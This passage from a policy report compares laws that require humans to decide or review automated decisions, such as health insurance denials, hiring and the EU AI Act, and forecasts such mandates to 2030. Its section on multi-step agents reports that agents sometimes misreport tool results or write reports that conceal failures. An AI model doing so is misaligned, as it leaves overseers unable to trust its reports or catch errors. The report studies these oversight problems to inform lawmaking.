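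In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI suggestion, for instance by having them decide first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, although people liked them less. But Chanda's physicians also answered first, and they still gave up correct answers when a citation seemed to support the system.

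Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences designed a trial of another aid for physicians using ChatGPT, described in DecenTrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The aid tells physicians how accurate the model generally is and colour-codes each recommendation by confidence. The colours could direct scrutiny to the doubtful cases, but only if they are accurate, because an error marked as confident could mislead a doctor as effectively as a convincing citation.

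### Agents that take many steps

Most of these experiments gave people one output at a time. AI agents carry out long tasks by themselves, such as searching files, writing messages and changing records, and they often ask the user for permission along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these requests cause "approval fatigue", in which users approve one after another until they stop paying close attention.

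The number of steps alone can make step-by-step approval impractical. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a recruitment agent takes 40 steps for each of 100 applications a day. At ten seconds per step, one person would need more than 11 hours to approve them all. Many steps would also take longer than ten seconds to understand, because the reviewer would have to know what the agent had already done and what it planned to do next.

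According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced programmers take shortcuts when they review an agent's work. They treat its plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes the tests. But agents sometimes misreport tool results or produce reports that conceal failures, and an early error can affect every later step.

One response is to require approval only for actions with serious consequences. A rule that a human must decide refusals already works this way. An insurer's agent could gather records and compare them with the criteria unsupervised, as long as a clinician decided any refusal. The clinician would still depend on the file the agent assembled, and might never learn of a record it left out. Mitchell and colleagues want to keep oversight, and recommend deliberate pauses at important points, interfaces that help people regain their understanding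 of the task, staff rotation, and practice that preserves skills.

### How defenders of mandates reply

Defenders of human oversight can argue that the experiments are mostly evidence against bad oversight. A person with little time, no clear instructions and no reason to disagree will perform poorly, so the law should improve those conditions instead of removing the person. Physicians followed ChatGPT's errors even after 20 hours of training, which shows that training alone is not enough, but training addresses only part of one condition. The defenders' argument would be stronger with more field trials that met all four conditions.

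They can also question the comparison with AI alone. Medical researchers can check answers against a known diagnosis, but a lender cannot check whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so it may not know whether its software belongs in the first row of the table or the last. A reviewer offers some protection if the system turns out to be much worse than its developer claimed. That protection is weakest against biases the reviewer shares, as the Joint Research Centre found.

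Raj Manrai, who worked on the Boston emergency study, said in KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) that the model's better diagnoses do not support replacing doctors, whatever some companies may say. The model read only text, while a doctor also sees and hears the patient.

Another argument for requiring a person to examine each case is that it limits how fast an organisation can act, even if reviewers are bad at catching errors. Software can repeat one mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. Australia could not have expanded Robodebt so quickly if officers had still had to investigate each discrepancy. But the requirement slows an organisation only if reviewers spend real time on each case, which they did not at Cigna.

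## How the laws differ in wording and effect

The table compares 16 of the laws and government directives described so far. It includes four of the ten state laws that require a person to take part in medical refusals.

| Law | Kind of mandate | Trigger | When the person acts | Qualifications | Who must comply | Who enforces | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human-decision rule; review right under some exceptions | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Before the decision, or on request | Authority and competence (guidelines) | Deployer | Data protection authorities, courts | 25 May 2018 |
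| EU Platform Work Directive | All three kinds | Decision taken or supported by a system | Before a suspension; otherwise during use or on request | Competence, training, authority | Platform | National authorities, courts | 2 December 2026, if the state has passed its law |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Supervision rule | High-risk purpose or product | During use | Competence, training, authority | Provider and deployer | National regulators | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
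| California SB 1120 | Human-decision rule | Medical necessity | Before a refusal | Licensed physician or competent licensed professional | Insurer | State health plan and insurance regulators | 1 January 2025 |
| Texas SB 815 | Human-decision rule (implied) | Adverse determination | Before a refusal | None stated | Insurer's reviewers | Insurance commissioner | 1 January 2026 |
| Washington SB 5395 | Human-decision rule | Medical necessity | Before a refusal | Licensed physician or health professional | Insurer | Insurance commissioner | 11 June 2026 |
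| Arizona HB 2175 | Human-decision rule | Medical necessity | Before a refusal | Medical director | Insurer | Insurance regulator | 1 July 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Review right | Tool materially influences an adverse decision | After, on request | Training, authority | Deployer | Attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
| California privacy rules | Opt-out or review right | Software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Before (opt-out) or after (appeal) | Authority, ability to interpret output | Larger businesses | State privacy agency | 1 January 2027 |
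| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Review right for most decisions | No meaningful human involvement | After, on request | None in the statute | Deployer | ICO | 5 February 2026 |
| Canada's directive | Human-decision rule | High-impact system (levels III and IV) | Before the decision | Training | Federal departments | Treasury Board | 2019 (issued) |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Supervision rule; appeals "when appropriate" | Output is a principal basis for a significant decision | During use, or on appeal | Training | Federal agencies | OMB and the agencies | 3 April 2026 |
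| US Directive 3000.09 | Supervision rule | Autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon | Mostly before activation | Training | Department of Defense | The same department | 2012; current text 2023 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Supervision rule | High-impact AI | During use | None listed | Supplier, as the ministry reads it | Science ministry | 22 January 2026 |
| China's data law, Article 24 | Right to refuse | Solely automated decision with major influence | After an objection | None stated | Deployer | Cyberspace regulator | 1 November 2021 |
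| Vietnam's AI law | Supervision rule | High-risk system | During use | None stated | Provider and deployer | Science ministry | 1 March 2026; older systems 2027 |

### What the laws have in common

In 13 of the 16 rows, the main duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that makes the decision or uses the system and also employs the reviewer. The EU and Vietnamese AI laws divide the duty between provider and deployer, and South Korea's ministry places it on suppliers.

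All 16 laws let software assist people in some way, though Texas is the only doubtful case because its ban might extend to software that recommends a refusal.

None of the 16 laws appears to set a minimum time for a review or a maximum error rate for reviewers. Some health insurance laws require checks on the software. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025), in the version the House adopted, requires insurers to review their tools' performance at least once a quarter. A tool could pass every such check even if doctors signed its refusals without reading the cases.

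Several laws limit how long insurers can take to decide on care. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) generally gives them five business days to decide on care the patient has not yet received, and 72 hours in urgent cases. For electronic requests, the Washington State Legislature allows three days, excluding holidays, or one day if the request is urgent. These deadlines protect patients from delay, but an understaffed insurer can most easily meet them by reviewing files faster.

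An error limit would be harder to write than a deadline because, as Baum and Laux point out, there is no agreed measure of when oversight is "safe enough". Legislators could still require organisations to measure how many errors their reviewers catch, without setting a minimum.

### The words that trigger the duty

The rules on automated decisions in the GDPR and the Chinese law cover only decisions that are "solely automated", which gives companies a reason to add a token reviewer. The UK's 2025 act includes the usual remedy in its definition, which counts only "meaningful human involvement", but someone still has to establish what the reviewer did.

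Baum and Laux trace the problem to the GDPR's negative wording. Read literally, Article 22 depends on whether a person was present in the decision process, while Article 14 of the AI Act depends on whether oversight was effective. Article 14 may therefore protect people better against systematic faults, though not against a single wrong refusal that nobody notices.

Colorado's law applies when software "materially influences" a decision, so companies have no incentive to add a token reviewer, but they also have little reason to employ a careful one. California's privacy rules reward careful review, which gives employers that don't review carefully a reason to exaggerate what their recruiters do. The Platform Work Directive covers decisions "taken or supported" by software. This trigger is probably the hardest to evade, since nobody has to measure how much the software mattered.

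As introduced, the Texas bill barred an algorithm from being the "sole basis" for refusing care and reserved the medical judgment for a physician or other licensed provider. The final text is stricter about the software, because it bars it from even "partly" making a refusal, but the new clause no longer specifies who must decide.

The effect of "sole" or "solely" also depends on where the word appears. A "sole basis" rule limits the software, while Arizona's law limits the doctor. Under the Arizona law, a medical director who combined a software score with a nurse's opinion might not be relying "solely" on either, but would still have to exercise independent medical judgment.

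The weaker "sole basis" wording can easily spread from one state to another. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a Kansas Legislative Research Department briefing for legislators, summarises Nebraska's law as a "sole basis" rule with disclosure duties. A legislature that copied only those parts would omit Nebraska's requirement that a physician make the refusal.

### Before the decision or on request

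A duty to review before the decision covers everyone affected, including people who would never use a right to review. In an invented example, an insurer refuses 10,000 requests for care, 500 of them wrongly. If a doctor must check every refusal and catches 30% of the errors, 150 patients get their care. If patients must ask for a review and 5% do, only 25 of the 500 will come forward, and even a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors will help only 20 of them.

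The second system would help as many people as the first only if 37.5% of the wrongly refused patients asked for a review. But it costs less per error corrected, because the reviewer reads 500 files instead of 10,000. It also lets people supply facts missing from the file. A legislature that can afford both systems should therefore require both, as the EU did for platform workers' suspensions.

### Who counts as qualified

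A requirement for a licensed physician is easier to check than one for a "competent" person, because a regulator can look up a license in a register, while competence is open to argument and a company can usually produce a training certificate. Arizona's rule is especially easy to check because it names a single post, the medical director. Existing state law also requires the director who refuses the care to sign the written denial (Arizona Legislature, 2025).

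However, a licence does not prove relevant knowledge. In California's statute, the words requiring competence in "the specific clinical issues" may apply only to professionals who are not doctors, so a dermatologist could arguably refuse coverage for heart surgery. Iowa avoids this by requiring a reviewer in the same or a similar specialty, but the insurer must send its attestation of the reviewer's qualifications to the doctor, not the patient, according to the National Law Review. Washington's insurers must give both the doctor and the patient the credentials, board certifications and specialty of the professional who oversaw the refusal.

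Relying on professional licences works only where a suitable profession exists. No licence shows that a recruiter can judge applicants fairly, so laws on hiring have to describe the reviewer's training and powers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires reviewers to have "necessary support" as well as competence, training and authority, which gives a regulator some basis for objecting to an impossible workload.

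### Refusals only

Requiring human review only for unfavourable decisions can greatly reduce the work involved. If an insurer receives 100,000 requests, approves 92% of them and spends ten minutes on each review, checking only the refusals takes about 1,300 hours instead of nearly 17,000. Patients whose requests are approved also get answers sooner.

Limiting human review to refusals saves little work unless most decisions are favourable. An employer with 400 applicants for one job must reject 399, so reviewers would still have to check almost every decision. This is a good reason to treat hiring and medicine differently, for example by requiring a person to decide medical refusals but letting rejected job applicants request a review.

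Legislators also have to define an unfavourable decision. The Texas rule covers findings that care is unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental, so it may not apply if software keeps sending a request back for more documents. California's rule also covers delays and modifications. Colorado's definition of an adverse outcome includes prices or terms so much worse than other people's that they are likely to limit access substantially.

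### Records and proof

Without records, a regulator has to take the reviewer's word for what happened. The Colorado General Assembly requires deployers to keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years after a decision. The EU AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping system logs, which could be too short for a job applicant who learns of a problem a year later. The logs may also record what the software did but not what the overseer read.

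Regular reporting can reveal patterns that no individual could see. Maryland's insurers must report whether they used AI in adverse decisions, and break down the figures by zip code, according to ResourcePro's *Maryland Updates Insurance Carrier Reporting*. Under the EU AI Act, employers must tell workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk AI system in the workplace.

Unlike the government directives, California's statute has an outside enforcer. The state's health plan regulator must check compliance during its periodic inspections and can impose a penalty for each failure. A wilful violation by a health plan is a crime.

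### A model clause for health insurance

The following clause combines the strongest elements of these laws:

> An insurer may deny, delay, reduce or end coverage on grounds of medical necessity only if a licensed physician practising in the relevant specialty has decided to do so. The physician must examine the patient's records and the treating doctor's recommendation, exercise independent judgment, and not default to any software output. The physician must also sign the decision and give reasons specific to the patient. The insurer must keep the software's output and a timed record of the physician's review for three years. On appeal, a different physician must decide without using AI. The regulator may audit these reviews at any time, and the insurer must prove that it complied.

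The specialty requirement comes from Iowa, the independent judgment requirement from Arizona, the rule against defaulting to the AI's output from Colorado, and the provision for audits at any time from Texas. The ban on AI in appeals adapts a Louisiana proposal that would apply when someone appeals because the insurer used AI, as described in Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance Decisions*. Approvals can still be automatic.

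### How an insurer could comply without a real review

A minimum review time would be easy to enforce but crude, because a physician could open every document, wait a minute and sign without reading it. A better check would be for an independent auditor to plant test files containing known errors among the real ones and report how many the physicians catch. The audit would need enough test files to be informative. If physicians caught 60 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably be between about 50% and 70%.

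The insurer could show the software's recommendation at the top of the screen, so that the physician sees it before forming a judgment. To prevent this, the clause could require the physician to make a provisional decision before seeing any recommendation. Experiments suggest that this reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

Software might also assemble the file and leave out the one scan that supports the patient's case. The Louisiana proposal would require a physician to review all the medical records, which is thorough but expensive when they run to a thousand pages. A cheaper rule would give the physician access to the full record and have auditors compare a sample of assembled files with the originals.

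A language model can write reasons that mention the patient's age, history and test results, so specific reasons no longer prove that anyone thought about the case. Bauer argues more generally that when AI makes persuasive expert documents almost free to produce, the only remaining evidence that the work is sound is a promise to pay if it fails. An insurance law could apply this idea by fining the insurer whenever an appeal shows that the physician ignored evidence already in the file. The fine would need to be set carefully, because insurers might approve some doubtful requests to avoid it.

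The insurer could comply with every paragraph and still pay physicians more for refusing care, or dismiss those who approve too much. Nebraska's ban on paying reviewers by the number of denials would prevent the first, and the Platform Work Directive's protection against dismissal would prevent the second.

An insurer could also avoid the words "medical necessity" by refusing requests as incomplete or not covered by the policy. The clause should therefore apply to any refusal that depends on a clinical judgment, and treat a request as approved if the insurer misses the legal deadline. Regulators would also need figures on every type of refusal, to see whether one type fell as another rose.

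Finally, each physician sees only individual files, so a software update could double the number of recommended refusals without anyone noticing. Baum and Laux warn that someone who is part of a decision process may lack the distance to oversee it, and suggest making an independent person responsible for reviewing overall patterns. The clause could require the insurer to appoint such a person, with the power to suspend the software, which would add a supervision rule to the human-decision rule.

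## How likely each kind of mandate is by 2030

A mandate can be certain in one place and almost impossible in another, so the table gives separate probability ranges for five propositions, each of which will be true or false on 1 January 2030. The ranges are judgements based on dates, votes and past rates of lawmaking.

| Proposition | Probability | Event that would change it most |
|---|---|---|
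| The EU AI Act's oversight duties apply to the listed sensitive uses | 85–93% | An EU proposal to postpone them past 2029 or indefinitely |
| At least 25 American states have a law, passed since 2024, requiring a person to decide or review medical refusals | 40–60% | An act of Congress overriding state rules on insurers' use of AI |
| A US federal statute requires human decisions in at least one private sector | 8–15% | A clause on insurance denials in a large bill that the president wants to sign |
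| A binding treaty on autonomous weapons is in force | 1–3% | Treaty talks outside the UN convention, starting by mid-2027 |
| Another large jurisdiction has loosened an existing mandate by legislation | 45–65% | The EU's final vote on Article 22 of the GDPR |

### The AI Act would have to slip twice more

The duties start on 2 December 2027 for recruitment, credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III. The EU has already delayed that date once, by 16 months. A second delay of the same length would move it to 2 April 2029, nine months before the test date. A third would move it to 2 August 2030 and make the proposition false. A single further delay could also make it false, but only if it lasted at least 25 months.

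There is perhaps a 30% chance of a second delay, because the reasons for the first remain. In October 2026 the EU was still developing technical standards and member states were still setting up supervisory authorities, according to a legal consultant quoted in Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026).

But there is little time to pass a second delay. The Commission proposed the first on 19 November 2025, and it took just over eight months to become law. DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that negotiators failed to agree at a meeting on 28 April 2026, about three months before the original deadline. If a second delay took as long as the first, the Commission would have to propose it by late March 2027. If it has proposed nothing by that summer, a second delay becomes much less likely.

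A third delay would need a proposal by about July 2028, and Parliament would be considering it in the year before the European elections of June 2029. If there is a second delay, the chance of a third is perhaps one in six, so the chance of both is about 5%. Adding 3% for one very long delay and 2% for repeal gives a 10% chance that the duties do not apply on the test date. Repeal is unlikely because legislators could have abandoned the high-risk rules in 2026 but kept them.

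The EU is much more likely to narrow its oversight requirements than to repeal them. There is perhaps a 30–40% chance that by 2030 it will have removed at least one use from its list of high-risk uses or weakened the oversight duties. Critics such as Raposo still want lighter duties for high-risk systems. The proposition would still be true if the duties covered most of the listed uses.

Regulations could also mandate human oversight by 2030 while many older systems remain exempt. Soares (2026) warns in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that some of the most sensitive systems could stay exempt permanently, and any further delay would exempt more.

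### Fourteen more states in three sessions

Ten states will have a qualifying rule on health insurance denials in January 2027, and Minnesota is probably an eleventh. Since 25 August 2026, Minnesota has barred insurers from using AI alone to refuse care without human review, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026).

Two of these eleven states passed their laws in 2024, three in 2025 and six in 2026. To reach 25, another 14 states would have to pass similar laws in the 2027 to 2029 sessions, or about 4.7 a year.

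| New states per year | Basis | Total on 1 January 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pace of 2025 | 20 |
| 3.7 | Average of 2024–2026 | 22 |
| 4.7 | Pace needed | 25 |
| 6 | Pace of 2026 | 29 |

These totals assume that every law takes effect in time. Many state laws start on 1 January of the following year, so a law passed in spring 2029 could narrowly qualify. But legislators sometimes allow longer. Illinois passed its downcoding law in 2026 and gave insurers until 2028. If none of the 2029 laws applied in time, states would need to pass seven a year in 2027 and 2028.

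Enough bills are being introduced to sustain the necessary pace. Manatt Health counted 45 bills on insurers' use of AI in 2026, of which six had become law by the summer. At that rate, passing 14 more laws would take about 105 bills, or 35 a year. This estimate is optimistic because some of the bills require only disclosure and several may be competing proposals in the same state. Public Citizen, a consumer group, listed 53 proposals in 25 states when it launched its own tracker.

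Pennsylvania and Oklahoma are among the states that could adopt a mandate next. RISE still listed their bills as pending in August 2026. Pennsylvania's bill would require a health care provider to examine the patient's records and exercise judgment independent of the AI's recommendation, according to Mondaq. Oklahoma's would require a "qualified human professional" to review each decision but would let that person rely on the AI's output. A New Hampshire bill would allow only a qualified health care provider to issue refusals.

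Federal pressure has not deterred Republican states so far. Georgia's governor signed the state's law even though a White House order had threatened to withhold money from states with "excessive" AI regulation, as WSB Radio's *Georgia moves to keep humans involved in AI healthcare decisions* reports. Congress could still override such laws, but KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care Could Shape Public Trust* (2026) considers broad preemption less likely now that Democrats have won control. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would have overridden only state laws on developing AI models and expressly exempted laws on using them.

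The main reason for doubt is that the most willing states may already have acted. According to KFF, at least 25 states had issued guidance based on the insurance commissioners' model bulletin by April 2026. Some legislators may think this guidance is enough.

The estimate also depends heavily on counting only laws passed since 2024. If older laws that allow only clinicians to issue medical refusals also count, half the states probably meet the standard today, and the probability for 2030 is above 90%.

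### A federal statute

In 2023 Senators Bob Casey and Brian Schatz introduced the No Robot Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying exclusively on automated systems for decisions such as hiring and dismissal, but it lapsed without a vote. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* reported in October 2026 that bills resembling the state laws on health plans were pending in Congress. None appears close to passing before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

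Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed a broader framework. It would let people challenge a consequential automated decision and receive "timely review by a qualified human decision-maker", according to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026). It is a set of principles, not yet a bill. Even if Congress enacted it as described, a right to human review would not make the proposition true.

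Congress has come closer to acting on WISeR, the Medicare pilot in which technology companies review requests for care. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment, with bipartisan support, to block funding for the pilot in fiscal year 2027. In July senators split along party lines over a Democratic measure to repeal the pilot. Ending WISeR would not create any requirement that humans make these decisions, but the committee's vote suggests that some Republicans would support limits on AI in prior authorization.

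The new Congress will have more members who favour regulation, though not enough to pass it alone. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans to join them. To override a veto, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

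The easiest route would be a short clause in a large health or spending bill. For instance, regulations already require a health professional to review medical denials in Medicare Advantage. Congress could write that requirement into statute and specify that the professional must make the decision. Private insurers run those plans, so this would count. It would cost them little because they already have to employ the reviewers.

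There is perhaps a 20% chance that Congress passes a human-decision rule for some private sector by the end of 2029, and a 60% chance that the rule, if passed, would apply by the test date, which gives a combined chance of 12%. A president who takes office in January 2029 might be more willing to sign one, but companies would then have less than a year to prepare. If a right to human review also counted, the range would rise to about 15–25%.

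### How long arms treaties take

Past treaties suggest how long governments need once they have formally committed to negotiating one.

| Treaty | Start of the process | Entry into force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines | October 1996 | March 1999 | 2 years 5 months |
| Cluster munitions | February 2007 | August 2010 | 3 years 5 months |
| Explosive remnants of war | December 2002 | November 2006 | 3 years 11 months |
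| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | December 2016 | January 2021 | 4 years 1 month |
| Arms trade | December 2009 | December 2014 | 5 years |

The UN conference on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026, about three years and one month before the test date. Only the mines treaty took less time than that, and its supporters had agreed from the start to write a ban. The UN expert group has no such agreement and may work until late 2028.

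Even if the states unexpectedly adopted a binding protocol in November 2028, twenty states would have to ratify it by 1 July 2029 for it to be in force on the test date. The mines treaty took about 17 months from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, the protocol would enter into force in April 2030, after the test date.

Supporters could instead negotiate without the states that object, as states did for mines and cluster munitions. If this took as long as the mines treaty, they would have to begin by about July 2027 to finish by 2030. Few governments are likely to abandon the UN process so soon after giving it two more years.

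### Who might loosen a mandate next

The UK's rewriting of Article 22 in February 2026 is the clearest recent case of a government relaxing a mandate that already applied. This proposition requires a large jurisdiction (the EU, a G20 country or an American state with at least ten million people) to pass legislation that narrows or removes a duty that applied in December 2026. The change must apply on the test date. Another postponement of the AI Act would not count, because its main oversight duties have not started.

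The EU is the most likely to loosen its mandate. Its Council has resisted the Commission's full rewrite of Article 22, but Parliament has not taken a position, so the chance that the article is loosened is perhaps 30%. South Korea is considering many amendments to its AI law, but some would extend the duty, and the chance of a net relaxation is about 20%. Other large jurisdictions together might add another 20% chance of a relaxation.

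If the three events are independent, the probability that none happens is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 45%, which leaves about 55% for at least one. They are not entirely independent, since a recession or fear of falling behind in AI could push several governments the same way. This correlation makes the estimate less certain and slightly lower.

Governments can change internal directives more easily. There is perhaps a 35% chance that Washington will loosen the rules for federal agencies by 2030, and a similar chance that the Pentagon will loosen its directive on autonomous weapons. Including both raises the chance that at least one mandate is loosened to about 80%.

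### Forecasts and opinion polls

No published forecast or expert survey appears to cover human-oversight mandates. On the forecasting site Metaculus, ten people put the chance that a regulator would ban the deployment of AI agents in an OECD country before 2030 at 28%, though their forecasts ranged widely (*Will any regulatory body ban the deployment of AI agents*, 2025). A ban is much more drastic than a duty to supervise, so the figure is a poor guide to any of the five propositions.

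The same page gives a 35% chance that the United States will require safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. That question is closer to the proposition about a federal statute, but an executive order or regulation would also satisfy it. Both forecasts predate the 2026 elections. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gives an even older forecast, from December 2025, of a 1% chance that Congress would pass substantive AI legislation by the end of that month.

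Polls are more relevant, and respondents consistently favour human involvement. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults. Fewer than one in ten would accept an unsupervised AI decision about who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or faster access to a medical procedure, and between 45% and 54% opposed using AI in those decisions at all. Among Democrats, 62% supported strict regulation, as did 57% of Republicans. The sample was not random, although the researchers weighted it to match the population.

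More than 73% of the 2,122 adults in a Johns Hopkins poll wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). In Ohio, more than 70% of participants in a study by the survey centre CHRR mentioned human oversight of critical decisions when asked what would make AI trustworthy. In Michigan, 65% of 641 registered voters strongly supported banning health insurers from using AI to deny claims, according to MIRS's *65% Of Michiganders Don't Want AI Used To Deny Insurance Claims* (2026). A progressive group commissioned that poll, but 58% of Republicans agreed.

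These results help explain why the state insurance laws pass so easily, but they are weaker evidence that voters would punish a legislator who opposed one. The polls, as reported, did not measure whether people would accept higher premiums or slower decisions in return for a human reviewer. An NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues found that AI and data centres were a major consideration for more than half of voters in November, but those voters may have cared more about electricity bills than automated decisions.

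### Doctors, costs and better machines

Doctors' organisations are among the strongest supporters of mandates. The American Medical Association supports state rules on insurers' use of AI, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance*. But the profession is also preparing for less supervised AI. In October 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards convened a group to draft recommendations on tools that diagnose or prescribe with little or no direct physician involvement.

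Medical boards don't always prevail. In April 2026 Utah's licensing board demanded that the state suspend its trial of automated prescription renewals. The state refused, noting that doctors were still checking every renewal at that stage, but promised to consult the board about future agreements.

Scandals can also create pressure for new rules. In Washington state, one contractor in the WISeR pilot approved 47% of the requests it had decided by 30 March 2026, according to the Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*. The group campaigns against the pilot and wants to ban AI from making decisions that alter care. But WISeR already lets only licensed clinicians refuse requests, so the low approval rate is better evidence about the contractors' financial incentives than about whether humans make the decisions.

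The cost of human review makes mandates less likely, especially for routine work. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have limited therapists' reliance on AI. Opponents had complained that clinicians would constantly have to review and sign off on routine AI activity, and Newsom called the bill too broad. But he signed SB 947, which requires human review of automated employment decisions, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). Legislators can more easily justify the cost of a reviewer when someone may lose a job than when software is drafting notes.

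Governments also create cost pressure through the rates they pay. ACCESS, a new Medicare programme for chronic conditions, pays at most $180 to $360 per patient per year for some kinds of care. Manatt Health expects participants to rely heavily on automation because these rates are far below current market prices for comparable services.

AI that outperforms its reviewers gives legislators another reason to relax mandates, but this will probably affect rules on medical treatment before rules on insurance denials. Idaho and Iowa considered bills in 2026 to license AI systems to provide medical services autonomously, but neither passed. In June the Food and Drug Administration cleared software from UpDoc that talks to patients and adjusts their medication doses within limits set by a clinician, so a human still makes a decision, but at an earlier stage.

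Better accuracy is a weaker argument for automating refusals of care than for automating diagnosis or driving, because the insurer saves money by refusing. Patients may accept that a machine diagnoses better than their doctor and still not trust the insurer that owns the machine. The state insurance laws are therefore less likely to be loosened as AI improves than rules in those other areas.

### Mandates that regulators enforce

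All five probabilities concern what the law will require. It is less likely that a regulator will have punished someone for neglecting oversight. If the start date holds, EU authorities will have had about 25 months to enforce the AI Act's duties for listed uses by 1 January 2030. France's data protection authority fined Google €50 million within eight months of the GDPR taking effect, but it had existed for decades, while many countries are still setting up their AI regulators. There is perhaps a 10–25% chance that an EU authority will have fined a company for breaching Article 14 or 26 of the AI Act by that date.

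American insurance regulators are better placed to enforce these rules because they already inspect insurers, and California's rule will have applied for five years by 2030. There is perhaps a 50–70% chance that by then at least one state will have publicly penalised an insurer for refusing care without the human decision or review the law required. Such cases will probably concern missing reviewers or bulk denials, which are easier to prove than a reviewing doctor's lack of attention.

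The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) recommends that laws require human reviewers to demonstrate that they can override the system, and that organisations give staff regular practice working without it. A regulator could test reviewers' ability to override the system by planting errors for them to catch. No law compared above requires such a test for human reviewers generally, and the chance that a large jurisdiction will introduce one by 2030 is about 10%.
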